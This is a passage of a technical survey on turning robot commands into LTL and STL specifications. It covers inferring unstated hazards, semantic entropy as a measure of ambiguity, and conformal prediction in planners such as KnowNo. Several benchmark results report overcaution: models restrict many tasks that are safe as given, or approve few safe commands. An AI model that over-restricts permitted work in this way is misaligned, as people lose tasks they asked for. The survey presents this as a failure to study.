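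The method can also infer preferences that Alice does not have. Her likely routes to the door usually crossed a carpet, so the algorithm gave carpets a small positive weight. A cruder approach, which penalises any change to the scene, goes wrong more often. In one test, a toy train needs a fresh battery to keep running. A robot that avoids all side effects lets the train stop, against Alice's wishes, while Shah and colleagues' robot delivers the battery. The researchers admit, however, that the inferred preferences tend to favour the status quo, whereas people usually give commands to change something. They suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice when her command conflicts with those preferences and ask what she wants.

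Unstated constraints can also be inferred from past behaviour. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) gives an agent three unlabelled recordings of earlier tasks and an incomplete instruction, and tests whether it picks up preferences such as cleaning a surface before placing things on it. Recordings like these could reveal that someone always walks around wet floors, but only if at least one of them includes a wet floor.

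### Asking a language model for common-sense constraints

A language model can suggest constraints that nobody wrote down. In an example from *EMBGuard* (2026), the command is to clean a kitchen sink that has an electric blender in it. The guardrail stops the agent before it wipes the sink, identifies the electrical risk, and proposes moving the blender out first. In LTL, the revised task is an ordered visit, (¬wipe U blender_out) ∧ F wipe.

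A model can only apply an unstated safety constraint if it identifies the object that makes the command dangerous. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,512 pairs of commands, each pair referring to a single harmless-looking picture. In one pair, the safe command asks for a lit candle on the coffee table, and the hazardous one asks for it on the windowsill, next to the curtains. On average, the 13 models in the main comparison approved 88.1% of the safe commands but caught only 30.1% of the hazardous ones. They judged both commands in a pair correctly 24.1% of the time and gave both the same verdict in 70% of pairs. In 78% of the missed hazards across all 16 models tested, the model's explanation did not mention the dangerous object.

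Training a model to catch more hazards can also make it approve fewer safe commands. When *GuardianBench* trained a small Qwen model on written explanations, the model caught 99.3% of hazards, up from 50.8%, but approved only 26.4% of safe commands, down from 56.4%. A method that trained the verdict directly caught 96.7% of hazards and approved 94.1% of safe commands, on test items from the same benchmark.

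Current frontier models mostly err on the side of caution when asked to assess a scene. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 tasks that require choosing a response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking for missing information or proceeding under constraints. On single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead in only 4.6% of the cases that needed an intervention, and GPT-6 Astra in 6.5%. But they also restricted 49.2% and 41.7% of the tasks that were safe as given. On tasks with a sequence of images, these restriction rates were 42.1% and 26.3%. A translator that did the same would often add constraints the speaker doesn't want.

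A model can recognise that a constraint is needed and still propose a poor one. On image sequences where GPT-6 Astra correctly chose constrained execution and identified the risk, its proposed handling failed 27.1% of the time. The test is lenient because a response passes the constraint check if it covers at least half of the constraints in the reference answer.

GPT-6 Astra's caution here seems inconsistent with its behaviour on Sun and Zhang's robot arm. A likely explanation is that Cui and colleagues ask the model for a safety decision, while the robot arm's user only asks it to do a job. The scenes also differ, which limits the comparison, but the *IS-Bench* experiments support this explanation. Prompting agents to list hazards before planning improved safety by 9.3% on average but reduced task success by 9.4%. Requesting constraints in a separate step therefore seems better than expecting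 them to appear in the translation.

### Asking the speaker

Only the speaker knows whether she minds the wet floor. The system can ask her, but only if a rule, the scene or a model first indicates that she might.

She may also know less than the robot. If she is in room 4 and nobody has told her about the mopping, a yes to "Shall I take the short route?" doesn't show that she accepts the risk. The question has to mention the wet floor. Sun and Zhang's standard for an acceptable response likewise requires the agent to explain the risk and wait for confirmation.

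Models also differ widely in whether they ask. In *EmbodiSafety*'s image sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to choose clarification in 11.1% of the cases that called for it, GPT-6 Astra in 7.8%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller open model, in 87.8%. Asking about every conceivable hazard would be no better than not asking, because the speaker would soon stop reading the questions. Later sections cover when to ask and how to word the question.

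### Why repeated translations give no warning

A common way to detect problems is to translate a command several times and check whether the formulas agree. This check fails for the soup command because every attempt can produce F delivered, which gives a self-consistency of 100% but omits any constraint about the floor.

This agreement is expected, because repeated translation measures how much the model's output varies given the words, and the words don't mention the floor. A perfect translator of the words would produce the same specification every time, without the floor constraint. Some prompts even forbid the model to add assumptions about the domain, so a model that omits the constraint is following instructions.

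Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of adding G ¬wet. Ten attempts then all omit it with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. In most of the remaining cases, only one of the ten formulas contains the constraint, so a system that keeps the most common answer discards the only formula that protects the soup. Using a second model helps only if that model is more likely to add the constraint.

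Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in planning. When the constraints were unstated, GPT-5 mini's safe success rate was 0.00% in all three runs. The plans may have differed in other ways, but no run produced a safe success that could have exposed the problem by comparison.

Back-translation also fails to reveal the unstated constraint. The formula F delivered translates back to "eventually deliver the soup to room 4", which matches the command almost word for word. The speaker will probably approve it, because it omits the same constraint she did. She is more likely to notice the problem if the system shows her the planned route with the wet corridor marked on it.

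## Candidate formulas and how their disagreement is measured

Translating a command repeatedly can show that its words support more than one formula, though it cannot reveal a hazard that the command never mentions. To use this information, a system has to keep several candidate formulas, identify which ones mean the same thing, and measure how the rest differ.

### Where the candidates come from

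A language model writes a formula one token (a symbol or a piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Beam search uses these probabilities to look for the most probable complete formulas. With a beam of five, it extends five partial formulas at each step and keeps the five most probable results. Beam search returns the same candidates on every run. But it ranks strings, so if the model assigns a high probability to one reading, all five candidates can be different ways of writing that reading. It also needs the token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

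Repeated sampling needs only the model's output. The system sends the same prompt several times, and the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the frequency of a formula estimates its probability under the model. Rare formulas are easy to miss. A formula with a probability of 5% will be missing from ten samples about 60% of the time, and a system needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of producing it.

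In n-best parsing, a parser lists the n best ways of grouping a sentence's words into phrases, and fixed rules turn each grouping into a formula. Any difference between two candidate formulas therefore comes from a difference in grouping, such as what "while avoiding A" modifies. The method finds only structural ambiguities. It would not detect that "the bowl" could refer to either of two bowls, because the parse tree is the same for both.

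A system can also prompt a language model to list the possible readings of a command. Fushimi and colleagues did this with ChatGPT as a comparison for their own method. A list may include readings that ten samples would miss, but it doesn't show how often the model would produce each one.

### A method that keeps several parse trees

Fushimi and colleagues translate commands into STL in three stages. The first parses the command with a combinatory categorial grammar, in which every word has a category that determines what it can combine with. The parser returns up to 40 scored trees per sentence. For "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", some trees attach "while avoiding A" only to "reach C", and others to the whole of "reach B or reach C".

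In the second stage, each word or phrase has a fixed template, so two trees produce different formulas only if they combine the pieces differently. "Reach X" takes a time interval I and returns F_I X, "avoid X" returns G_I ¬X, "while" joins its two sides with ∧, and "within 10 seconds" supplies the interval [0,10]. If "while" joins the avoidance to C before "or" adds B, the result is the local formula, which allows the robot to pass through A on its way to B. If "or" combines B and C first, the result is the global formula.

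The third stage converts the results into STL and discards any that are incomplete. Rewriting rules then bring equivalent formulas into a common form, and the system adds up the scores of all the trees that lead to the same formula. A formula with total score s_j gets the probability

p_j = s_j / (s_1 + … + s_m)

where m is the number of different formulas left.

The study covers 12 sentences. Seven have one reading, and the method returned one formula for each. For the other five, it recovered all 14 readings that Fushimi and colleagues had identified by hand.

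| Command | Readings | Most probable | Least probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 s, reach B or reach C while avoiding A | 2 | 67.7% | 32.3% |
| B within 10 s or C within 15 s while avoiding A | 2 | 86.3% | 13.7% |
| B within 10 s and then C within 15 s while avoiding A | 2 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| B, then C, then D, each with a time limit, while avoiding A | 3 | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| B, then C or D, each with a time limit, while avoiding A | 5 | 50.0% | 0.01% |

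Fushimi and colleagues acknowledge that this demonstration is very small. The same people chose the sentences, wrote the templates and identified the correct readings, so a perfect score is less impressive than it would be on somebody else's commands. Every sentence is about reaching or avoiding regions and includes the time limit that the method requires.

The probabilities should be trusted less than the formulas, because they reflect how the parser scores readings and the study doesn't compare them with human judgements. In the third command, the reading in which the robot avoids A throughout the task gets only 1%, although a speaker could easily mean it. A system that dropped candidates below 5% would lose this reading, and with it the requirement to avoid A on the way to B. If a language model gave the reading the same 1%, ten samples would miss it about 90% of the time. Adding up scores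 can also distort the ranking, because a meaning that the grammar happens to derive through two trees, each with a score of 0.2, outranks a meaning with a single tree that scores 0.3.

### Testing whether two formulas agree

Rewriting rules merge equivalent formulas only when a rule covers them. LTL has an exact test for equivalence. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if φ ∧ ¬ψ and ψ ∧ ¬φ are both unsatisfiable, meaning that no trace satisfies one formula and violates the other.

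*NeuroNL2LTL* runs this test with Spot, a software library that converts each of the two combined formulas into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces. Spot then checks whether each automaton accepts any trace. Any accepted trace is a distinguishing trace. For F k ∧ F l and F(k ∧ F l), where k is true in the kitchen and l in the lab, the earlier example of a robot that visits the lab and then the kitchen is one such trace.

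Deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows polynomially with the formula's length, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, and the automaton can have exponentially many states. This is rarely a problem for commands, because their formulas are short. *NeuroNL2LTL* ran Spot's equivalence test on 15 million generated formulas to check its conversion step. Ten samples form only 45 pairs, and usually not all of them need testing, because each new formula only has to be compared with one member of each existing group.

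The test matches propositions by name, so all the candidates have to use the same propositions. If one sample contains F lab and another contains F laboratory, the test treats them as different, and a difference in naming looks like ambiguity. It is worse if put_down means setting down the red box in one sample and setting down anything in another, because the test then counts two different tasks as one. *NeuroNL2LTL* therefore supplies a written definition of every proposition along with the requirement.

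A fixed list of propositions can also hide an ambiguity. If the list contains bring_bowl_1 but no proposition for the other bowl, every sample will agree on the bowl, whichever one the speaker wanted.

### Ten translations of one command

Suppose that a model translates "Check the kitchen and the lab" ten times.

| Formula | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F k ∧ F l | 3 | both rooms, in any order |
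| F l ∧ F k | 2 | both rooms, in any order |
| F(k ∧ F l) | 4 | the lab at some point after the kitchen |
| F(k ∧ F l) ∧ F l | 1 | the lab at some point after the kitchen |

The most common string is F(k ∧ F l), so a system that votes over strings would impose an order on the visits. But the first two formulas are equivalent, and so are the last two, since F(k ∧ F l) already requires a visit to the lab. Merging equivalent formulas leaves five samples for each meaning, so the vote is tied.

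Entropy measures how widely the samples spread. If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is 0 bits if all samples fall into one group and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. Over the four strings, with shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.85 bits. Over the two meanings, it is exactly 1 bit. Merging has removed the variation in spelling and kept the variation in meaning. Self-consistency, the share of the largest group, is 50%. How well it detects wrong formulas is a matter for the section on statistical guarantees.

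Sundarsingh and colleagues count votes over the next symbol, not over complete formulas, so equivalent formulas can split the vote. After the first F, some samples continue with k and others with l, although both may lead to the same task. To handle this when they calibrate their system, they choose, at each step, the correct symbol that the model proposes most often.

Entropy over groups of equivalent outputs is called semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced for ordinary text in 2023. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sample several answers, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two text answers are usually grouped together if each entails the other, which a trained classifier estimates. For formulas, the two satisfiability checks determine this exactly, because φ entails ψ precisely when φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable.

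The original version weights each group by the probabilities of its strings, so it needs access to those probabilities, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out. The version in the example above only counts samples, and *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) calls it discrete semantic entropy.

Small samples make the entropy look lower than it is. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* cites work by McCabe and colleagues that finds this bias in common estimates and corrects it by estimating how many groups exist. The bias is mild for two equally probable groups, where the true entropy is 1 bit and ten samples give 0.92 bits on average. The bias matters more when the samples miss whole groups.

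A 5–5 split is also weak evidence that a model assigns equal probability to the two meanings. If a model produces the ordered formula 70% of the time, about one in every ten sets of ten samples will still split 5–5.

### Equivalence within an environment

On some maps, the same runs satisfy both meanings above. Suppose the robot starts in the corridor and can reach the lab only through the kitchen. Any run that visits both rooms then visits the kitchen before the lab, so it satisfies both F(k ∧ F l) and F k ∧ F l.

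Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent within an environment if every trace that the environment allows either satisfies both or violates both. To test this, a system describes the environment with a formula μ and checks whether μ ∧ φ ∧ ¬ψ and μ ∧ ψ ∧ ¬φ are both unsatisfiable. Here μ is ¬l W k, which means the robot cannot enter the lab unless it has been in the kitchen. With this μ, all ten samples form one group, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.

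The result depends on where the robot starts. A robot that starts in the lab satisfies F k ∧ F l as soon as it reaches the kitchen, but it must then return to the lab to satisfy F(k ∧ F l). Not every ordering formula belongs to the group, either. The strict ordered visit allows only one visit to the kitchen before the lab, so a robot in the corridor can still violate it by entering the kitchen, leaving, and entering again before it reaches the lab.

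*AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) uses a similar definition for database queries, treating two as different only if they return different results from the database in question. "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean the activities that all gyms share or a separate list for each gym. To make sure such questions were ambiguous, Saparina and Lapata generated databases in which the queries for the two readings return different results.

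Two readings that give the same result now can give different results later. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) calls this latent ambiguity. Its example is a question about the tallest building in the world, which may have the same answer whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, though the answer to a follow-up question could depend on which measure the speaker had in mind. For a robot that checks the rooms once, equivalence on the current map is enough. If the command is a standing task and somebody opens a second door to the lab, the two formulas are no longer equivalent, so the system should keep both and repeat the equivalence test whenever the map changes or turns out to be wrong.

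### Do the samples cover the readings people see?

An even split between two formulas is useful only if one of them is what the speaker meant. In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023) tested whether models produce both first-order logic readings of ambiguous sentences such as "the man saw the boy with the telescope". Their prompts contained the pieces needed for both formulas but no example of the ambiguity. For most models and types of ambiguity, a model's five most probable outputs never included both readings. The highest rate was 15%, for a 16-billion-parameter Codegen model on sentences like "the man drank and ate or swam". The five outputs tended to be variations of one formula.

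People were much more divided. Three annotators judged each of 80 sentences, and they disagreed on 38 of them. Their preferences also changed with each sentence's wording, while the Codegen model gave nearly the same extreme probability to most sentences of a given type. The model's entropy would therefore be low on many sentences that people interpret differently.

The examples in the prompt had a large effect on which reading the models produced. In a second experiment, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues put ten translated sentences of the same type in each prompt and varied how many followed each reading. In one of the models, for sentences like "every cow saw a dog", the share of outputs with one reading almost exactly matched its share in the prompt. Showing both readings in the prompt can therefore improve coverage, because it makes both more likely to appear. But sample frequencies also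 depend partly on the prompt's examples. In the kitchen-and-lab example, the 5–5 split could become 8–2 if more of the prompt's examples translated "and" as a sequence, even though the speaker's command would be the same.

Saparina and Lapata found similar gaps in database queries, even when they told the models that questions might be ambiguous and asked for a query for every reading. Llama 3 70B, the best model, produced 30.7% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions and a complete set for only 1.9% of them. GPT-4o produced a complete set for 0.4%. Using the top five beam search results instead of prompting for all readings helped some models and hurt others, and no model found a complete set for as many as 2% of the questions.

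Difficulty with the query language cannot explain most of this. For questions like the one about gyms, Llama wrote a correct query 90.4% of the time when the question stated one reading explicitly. If it had attempted both readings with that accuracy and independent errors, it would have gotten both right about 82% of the time, but it did so for only 2.9% of the questions. It also strongly favored certain readings. When a phrase could modify one noun or two, as in "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract", over 97% of its correct queries applied the phrase to both.

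These models are old, and current ones may well do better. ChatGPT did far better than these models on Fushimi and colleagues' five ambiguous commands, but it found neither of their two readings for the command to reach B and then C while avoiding A. In *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), one model lists the readings it produces by default, a second is trained to add the missing ones, and a third translates each reading into a query.

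### Shared bias and random noise

Ten samples from one model all come from the same distribution, so their agreement shows only that the distribution is concentrated. The *AMBROSIA* figures above include one example of a model habit that would look like certainty. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had higher entropy than correct ones only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper attributes this to models inheriting the misconceptions and repeating them confidently.

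A translator can do the same with order. If it always renders "visit the kitchen before the lab" as F(k ∧ F l), ten matching formulas will all permit an earlier visit to the lab. The soup command in the previous section is also a case where every formula omits the same requirement.

Disagreement is no easier to interpret. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, compare a model's distribution p over answers with the true distribution p*. For a command, p* could be the share of speakers who mean each reading when they use those words. They measure the model's error as

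KL(p* ∥ p) = Σ p*ᵢ log₂(p*ᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose the model splits evenly between the ordered and unordered formulas. If half of all speakers mean each formula, the error is 0. If every speaker means the unordered one, the error is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. The model's samples look the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so no measure computed from p alone can separate true ambiguity from the model's error. Their paper is about questions with several correct answers and sets aside ambiguity that a clarification could resolve, but the proof uses only the two distributions.

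When a command has only one reading, disagreement is a good warning of error, because at most half of the samples in a 5–5 split can be right. Consistent with this, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that uncertainty predicts errors better on unambiguous questions. Uncertainty detected ambiguity itself poorly. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that often have several readings, an ambiguous question had a higher entropy over groups than an unambiguous one only 54% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. Classifiers using the model's internal activations reached 71% to 73%.

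A system can learn more by sampling in two stages. It first lists the possible readings in plain words, such as "both rooms in any order" and "the kitchen first, then the lab", and then translates each one several times, say ten. Variation between readings suggests that the command is ambiguous, while variation among translations of the same reading suggests that the translator is unstable.

| | Translations of "any order" | Translations of "kitchen first" | Total entropy | Within readings | Between readings |
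|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous command, stable translator | 10 unordered | 10 ordered | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Unstable translator | 5 unordered, 5 ordered | 5 unordered, 5 ordered | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The total is the same in both rows, so only the two-stage procedure separates them.

In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) developed a version of this for database queries about patients, with a measure that allows for degrees of similarity. They also tested it on AmbigQA with human-written readings. Among questions whose answers varied a lot overall, accuracy was 56.6% when variation within readings was low and 21.1% when it was high. The separation was much weaker for some models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both the total and the within-reading measure predicted failures little better than chance.

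Nahum and colleagues argue for skipping the second stage when the aim is to detect ambiguity. A translator that writes the same formula for two different readings hides the ambiguity. This could easily happen with "the lab only after the kitchen" and "the lab at some point after the kitchen", since even experts write F(k ∧ F l) for both. A translator sensitive to wording can also write different formulas for two paraphrases of one reading, which makes the command look ambiguous when it isn't.

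The method lists clarifications in a single call, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy over the groups. Averaged over three benchmarks, it ranked an ambiguous input above an unambiguous one 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for methods that compare answers, and it used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. That is slightly better, but it is still a poor detector. A system can group formulas exactly, unlike the answers in these benchmarks, whereas to group clarifications it must estimate whether two texts mean the same. It therefore still seems worth translating the readings into formulas, and checking the translation when two readings produce equivalent formulas.

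Both approaches fail if the list of readings is incomplete. Using several models can widen the list. *CLAIM* (2026) does this, grouping the models' answers by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. This exposes a bias specific to one model, but not a convention that all the models learned from the same data. Models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the speaker, for example if one learned "then" from a dataset of ordered visits and another from a dataset of sequenced visits.

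## Conformal prediction in robot planners that ask for help

A robot that uses a measure of disagreement to decide whether to ask for help also needs a cutoff. A cutoff that suits one model may be too strict or too loose for another. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set the cutoff so that the system's options include the right answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. Robotics researchers first used it with language models that pick a robot's next action instead of writing a formula.

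### Calculating the threshold

Suppose a language model reads a command and gives a probability to each of several options, one of which the speaker wants. The method needs a calibration set, which is a collection of earlier commands for which somebody has recorded the right option. Each calibration case gets a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the right option fits the model's prediction:

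s = 1 − (the model's probability for the right option)

If the model gave the right option a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. If it gave only 0.2, the score is 0.8.

With N calibration cases and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. For 19 cases and 90% coverage, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If q is 0.7, the prediction set for a new command contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the model gives three options probabilities of 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17, the set contains the first two, and the robot asks which one the speaker wants.

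The 90% follows from exchangeability. The new command also has a nonconformity score, although nobody knows it yet, because nobody has told the robot which option is right. If the 20 commands are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It is below the 18th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the 18 smallest of all 20, which has a probability of 18/20. In that case the right option passes the threshold. In general,

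P(the prediction set contains the right option) ≥ 1 − ε

This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A weak model often gives the right option a low probability, which raises the calibration scores and therefore the threshold. More options then pass, and the robot asks more often, but coverage stays at 90%. But with fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than N at 90% coverage, and the system has to keep every option.

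The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 independent cases, about 8% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true coverage is below 80%. A robot that is calibrated once and then used for a year needs a stronger guarantee, which a larger calibration set and a slightly stricter target provide. With 400 cases, calibrating for about 89% coverage is enough to ensure at least 85% coverage for 99% of calibration sets.

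### KnowNo

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built a planner called KnowNo around this threshold. They describe it as the first use of conformal prediction for planning with language. In their main example, a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, and a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave."

The language model first receives a list of the objects, the command and some worked examples, and writes four different next steps, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then receives all five options as a multiple-choice question, and its probabilities for the letters serve as its confidence in the options. Ren and colleagues use letters because each letter is always one token, while the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which makes long and short steps hard to compare.

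If exactly one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the person the remaining options. The person picks the right one, supplies the missing step if the answer is E, or stops the robot if the right option isn't there. As long as the person answers correctly, the plan fails only when the prediction set lacks the right option, so 85% coverage means that 85% of plans succeed.

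Under this rule, the robot also stops for help when the set is empty. With the threshold above, probabilities of 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20 produce an empty set because none reaches 0.3. The robot then has no options to offer the person.

Tasks with several steps need a different calibration. If each of five steps has 90% coverage and the errors are independent, all five sets contain the right option only 59% of the time. The steps are also not exchangeable, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did before. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each whole task as one calibration case. Its score is one minus the lowest probability the model gives to a right option at any step, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 give a score of 0.6. In a new task, the robot applies the resulting threshold at each step. All the right options pass exactly when the one with the lowest probability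 passes, so the coverage holds for the whole task.

### How often KnowNo succeeded and asked

Ren and colleagues simulated a robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls, and tested three types of ambiguity separately: attributes (calling a bowl a "receptacle"), numbers ("a few blocks") and positions ("next to the green bowl", when the person wants one particular side). They ran 200 trials per type with a target of 85%. Overall, KnowNo came closer to the target than any alternative.

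The most informative comparison is with Simple Set, an uncalibrated method that adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a chosen level. KnowNo needed up to 24% less help for the same success rate, and its advantage grew as commands became more ambiguous. Another method, which estimated confidence by running 20 different prompts, did well at moderate success rates. In some scenes, however, none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so that option got a probability of zero and was left out of the set no matter how much help the robot could request.

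Two tests used real robots. In one, a robot sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which appeared in the prompt. In the other, a robot worked at an office kitchen counter, where some commands had unsafe readings, like the bowl command, and others had unclear pronouns, such as a request to dispose of "it" when one of two objects is rotten. Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success so that the two methods' help rates are comparable.

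| Test | Method | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | | 0 |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of commands |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of commands |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | | 0 |

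Help clearly improved the plans. In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target but task completion did not, because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it selects. KnowNo also asked for help often, on about two thirds of the kitchen commands and at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. Many of the commands were deliberately ambiguous, so it would probably ask fewer questions in an ordinary household.

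The guarantee does not limit how many questions the robot asks. A robot that offered every option every time would have perfect coverage. Ren and colleagues cite a theorem that the conformal set is the smallest on average if the model's probabilities are correct, but a language model's probabilities are only approximately correct. Most later work therefore keeps the multiple-choice format and looks for a better confidence score.

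### LBAP and feasibility

A language model can give a high probability to an option that is impossible in the current scene. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, reduce this problem by multiplying each option's probability by an estimate of its feasibility. In their example, someone asks for "my coffee cup", and the robot has detected a cup, a mug and some furniture, but nothing labelled "coffee cup".

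| Option | Model probability | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up coffee cup | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Pick up mug | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| Pick up cup | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| Go to table | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 |

With a cutoff of 0.2 on the model's own probabilities, two options remain and the robot asks about an object it has not detected. With a cutoff of 0.4, it tries to pick that object up. With a cutoff of 0.2 on the products, only the mug remains.

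Mullen and Manocha tested three feasibility estimates. The first is 1 if the robot has detected every object in the option and 0 otherwise. The second averages an image model's confidence in those objects. For the third, a language model judges whether the action is "possible and safe", so this estimate can also rule out putting the metal bowl in the microwave. The first estimate takes the least computation but is the most sensitive to missed detections. If the detector misses the object that the person wants, the right option scores 0 and the robot never considers it.

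*LBAP*, a revised version of the paper (Mullen and Manocha, 2024), presents the method as Bayesian inference that accounts for both scene grounding (what is in the scene) and world knowledge. In a Bayesian calculation, the model's probability is the prior, feasibility acts as the evidence, and the products are divided by their sum so that they total 1. The earlier version omits this division. The products above add up to 0.53, so dividing by that sum would give the mug about 0.59.

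In the block-moving simulation, the first estimate reduced the help rate from KnowNo's 30.1% to 8.9% at a success rate of 60%. On the kitchen tasks, multiplying the first and third estimates reduced the help rate from 63% to 42% at a success rate of 70%. These are large reductions, but a household robot that plans correctly 70% of the time is not very useful. Ren and colleagues' kitchen planner, which used an older model, reached 62% without any help. The kitchen robot also had no arm, so a person moved the objects it selected.

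Mullen and Manocha obtained these figures by trying a range of cutoffs and comparing the resulting curves, so the figures have no coverage guarantee. One would be easy to add, because the conformal argument works for any score, including the product. Part of the gap could also come from prompting. Mullen and Manocha learned from Ren and colleagues that the original simulation used different worked examples for each type of ambiguity, so the prompt itself indicated the type. Mullen and Manocha used a single prompt for all three types, which is more realistic.

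Feasibility helps resolve an ambiguous command only when it differs between the options. If two plastic bowls are on the counter, the robot can pick up either one safely, so both probabilities shrink by the same factor and the speaker's intention is as unclear as before.

### Introspective Planning

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) try to improve the model's reasoning before it gives any probabilities. They start with 400 commands for which people have marked the valid options. For each command, a language model explains in writing why those options are valid. For a new command, the system retrieves the three most similar of the 400 and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then writes out its reasoning about the new command and scores the options.

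The model receives the correct options before it generates an explanation, so it is less likely to store a wrong one. Liang and colleagues found that two earlier retrieval methods, which had the model reason without the correct options, often stored misleading examples and did little better than simpler prompts.

The tests used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen commands with extra safety cases. The conformal versions had a target of 85%. In the direct version, the model names the valid options itself and the system applies no threshold.

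| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Clear commands that led to a question | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Confident choices that were overconfident or wrong | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Set exactly equal to the valid options | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

KnowNo asked questions for about half of the commands that needed none, and retrieved reasoning almost eliminated these unnecessary questions. Liang and colleagues introduced the last three measures because success and help rates can look good even when the robot asks a poor question. For example, if someone asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite and an apple, the trial counts as a success because the set contains the right answer.

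The direct version beat the conformal one on every measure of accuracy. This is probably because a conformal threshold has to be loose enough for the commands on which the model is badly wrong, so it admits irrelevant options on all the others. Liang and colleagues note that the direct version has no guarantee, but this objection is weaker than it sounds because test results also provide statistical evidence. If future commands resemble the 200 in the test and nobody tuned the prompts on them, 193 successes put the true success rate above about 92% with 99% confidence. Conformal prediction adds control because the user can choose a target rate in advance, such as 85% or 95%, and the threshold adjusts.

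### Later methods

*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to make conformal prediction sets smaller, and reports consistently smaller sets and lower help rates than its baselines. But when Mullen and Manocha fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on simulated tasks, help rates rose by 14% on average, mainly because of types of ambiguity that were missing from the training data.

Another approach is to estimate different sources of uncertainty separately. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate whether the command is clear, how familiar the task is and how likely the plan is to succeed. To estimate familiarity, they train one network on known tasks to imitate a second, random network. The trained network imitates less accurately on tasks unlike the known ones, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar task.

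Yin and colleagues measure the area under a curve of success rate against help rate. A larger area means that the robot asks for help mainly on the commands it would otherwise get wrong. Their method scored 0.547 on the kitchen tasks and 0.732 on the block-moving tasks, compared with 0.395 and 0.351 for KnowNo. The comparison uses only the probability of KnowNo's top option, not its prediction sets, so it tests the confidence score and not the conformal method. Introspective Planning scored 0.005, which Yin and colleagues say may be because its success rate was already high before any help. The measure evidently gives low scores to planners that have little to gain from asking.

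When Yin and colleagues combined KnowNo's probability with a language model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the command was ambiguous, the kitchen score rose from 0.395 to 0.501. The probabilities alone had missed information about ambiguity that the model could supply when prompted. Their own method still merges its estimates into one number, so a high value doesn't show whether the robot should ask the speaker or find a better plan. They also acknowledge that the number isn't calibrated and that the method needs training for each set of tasks.

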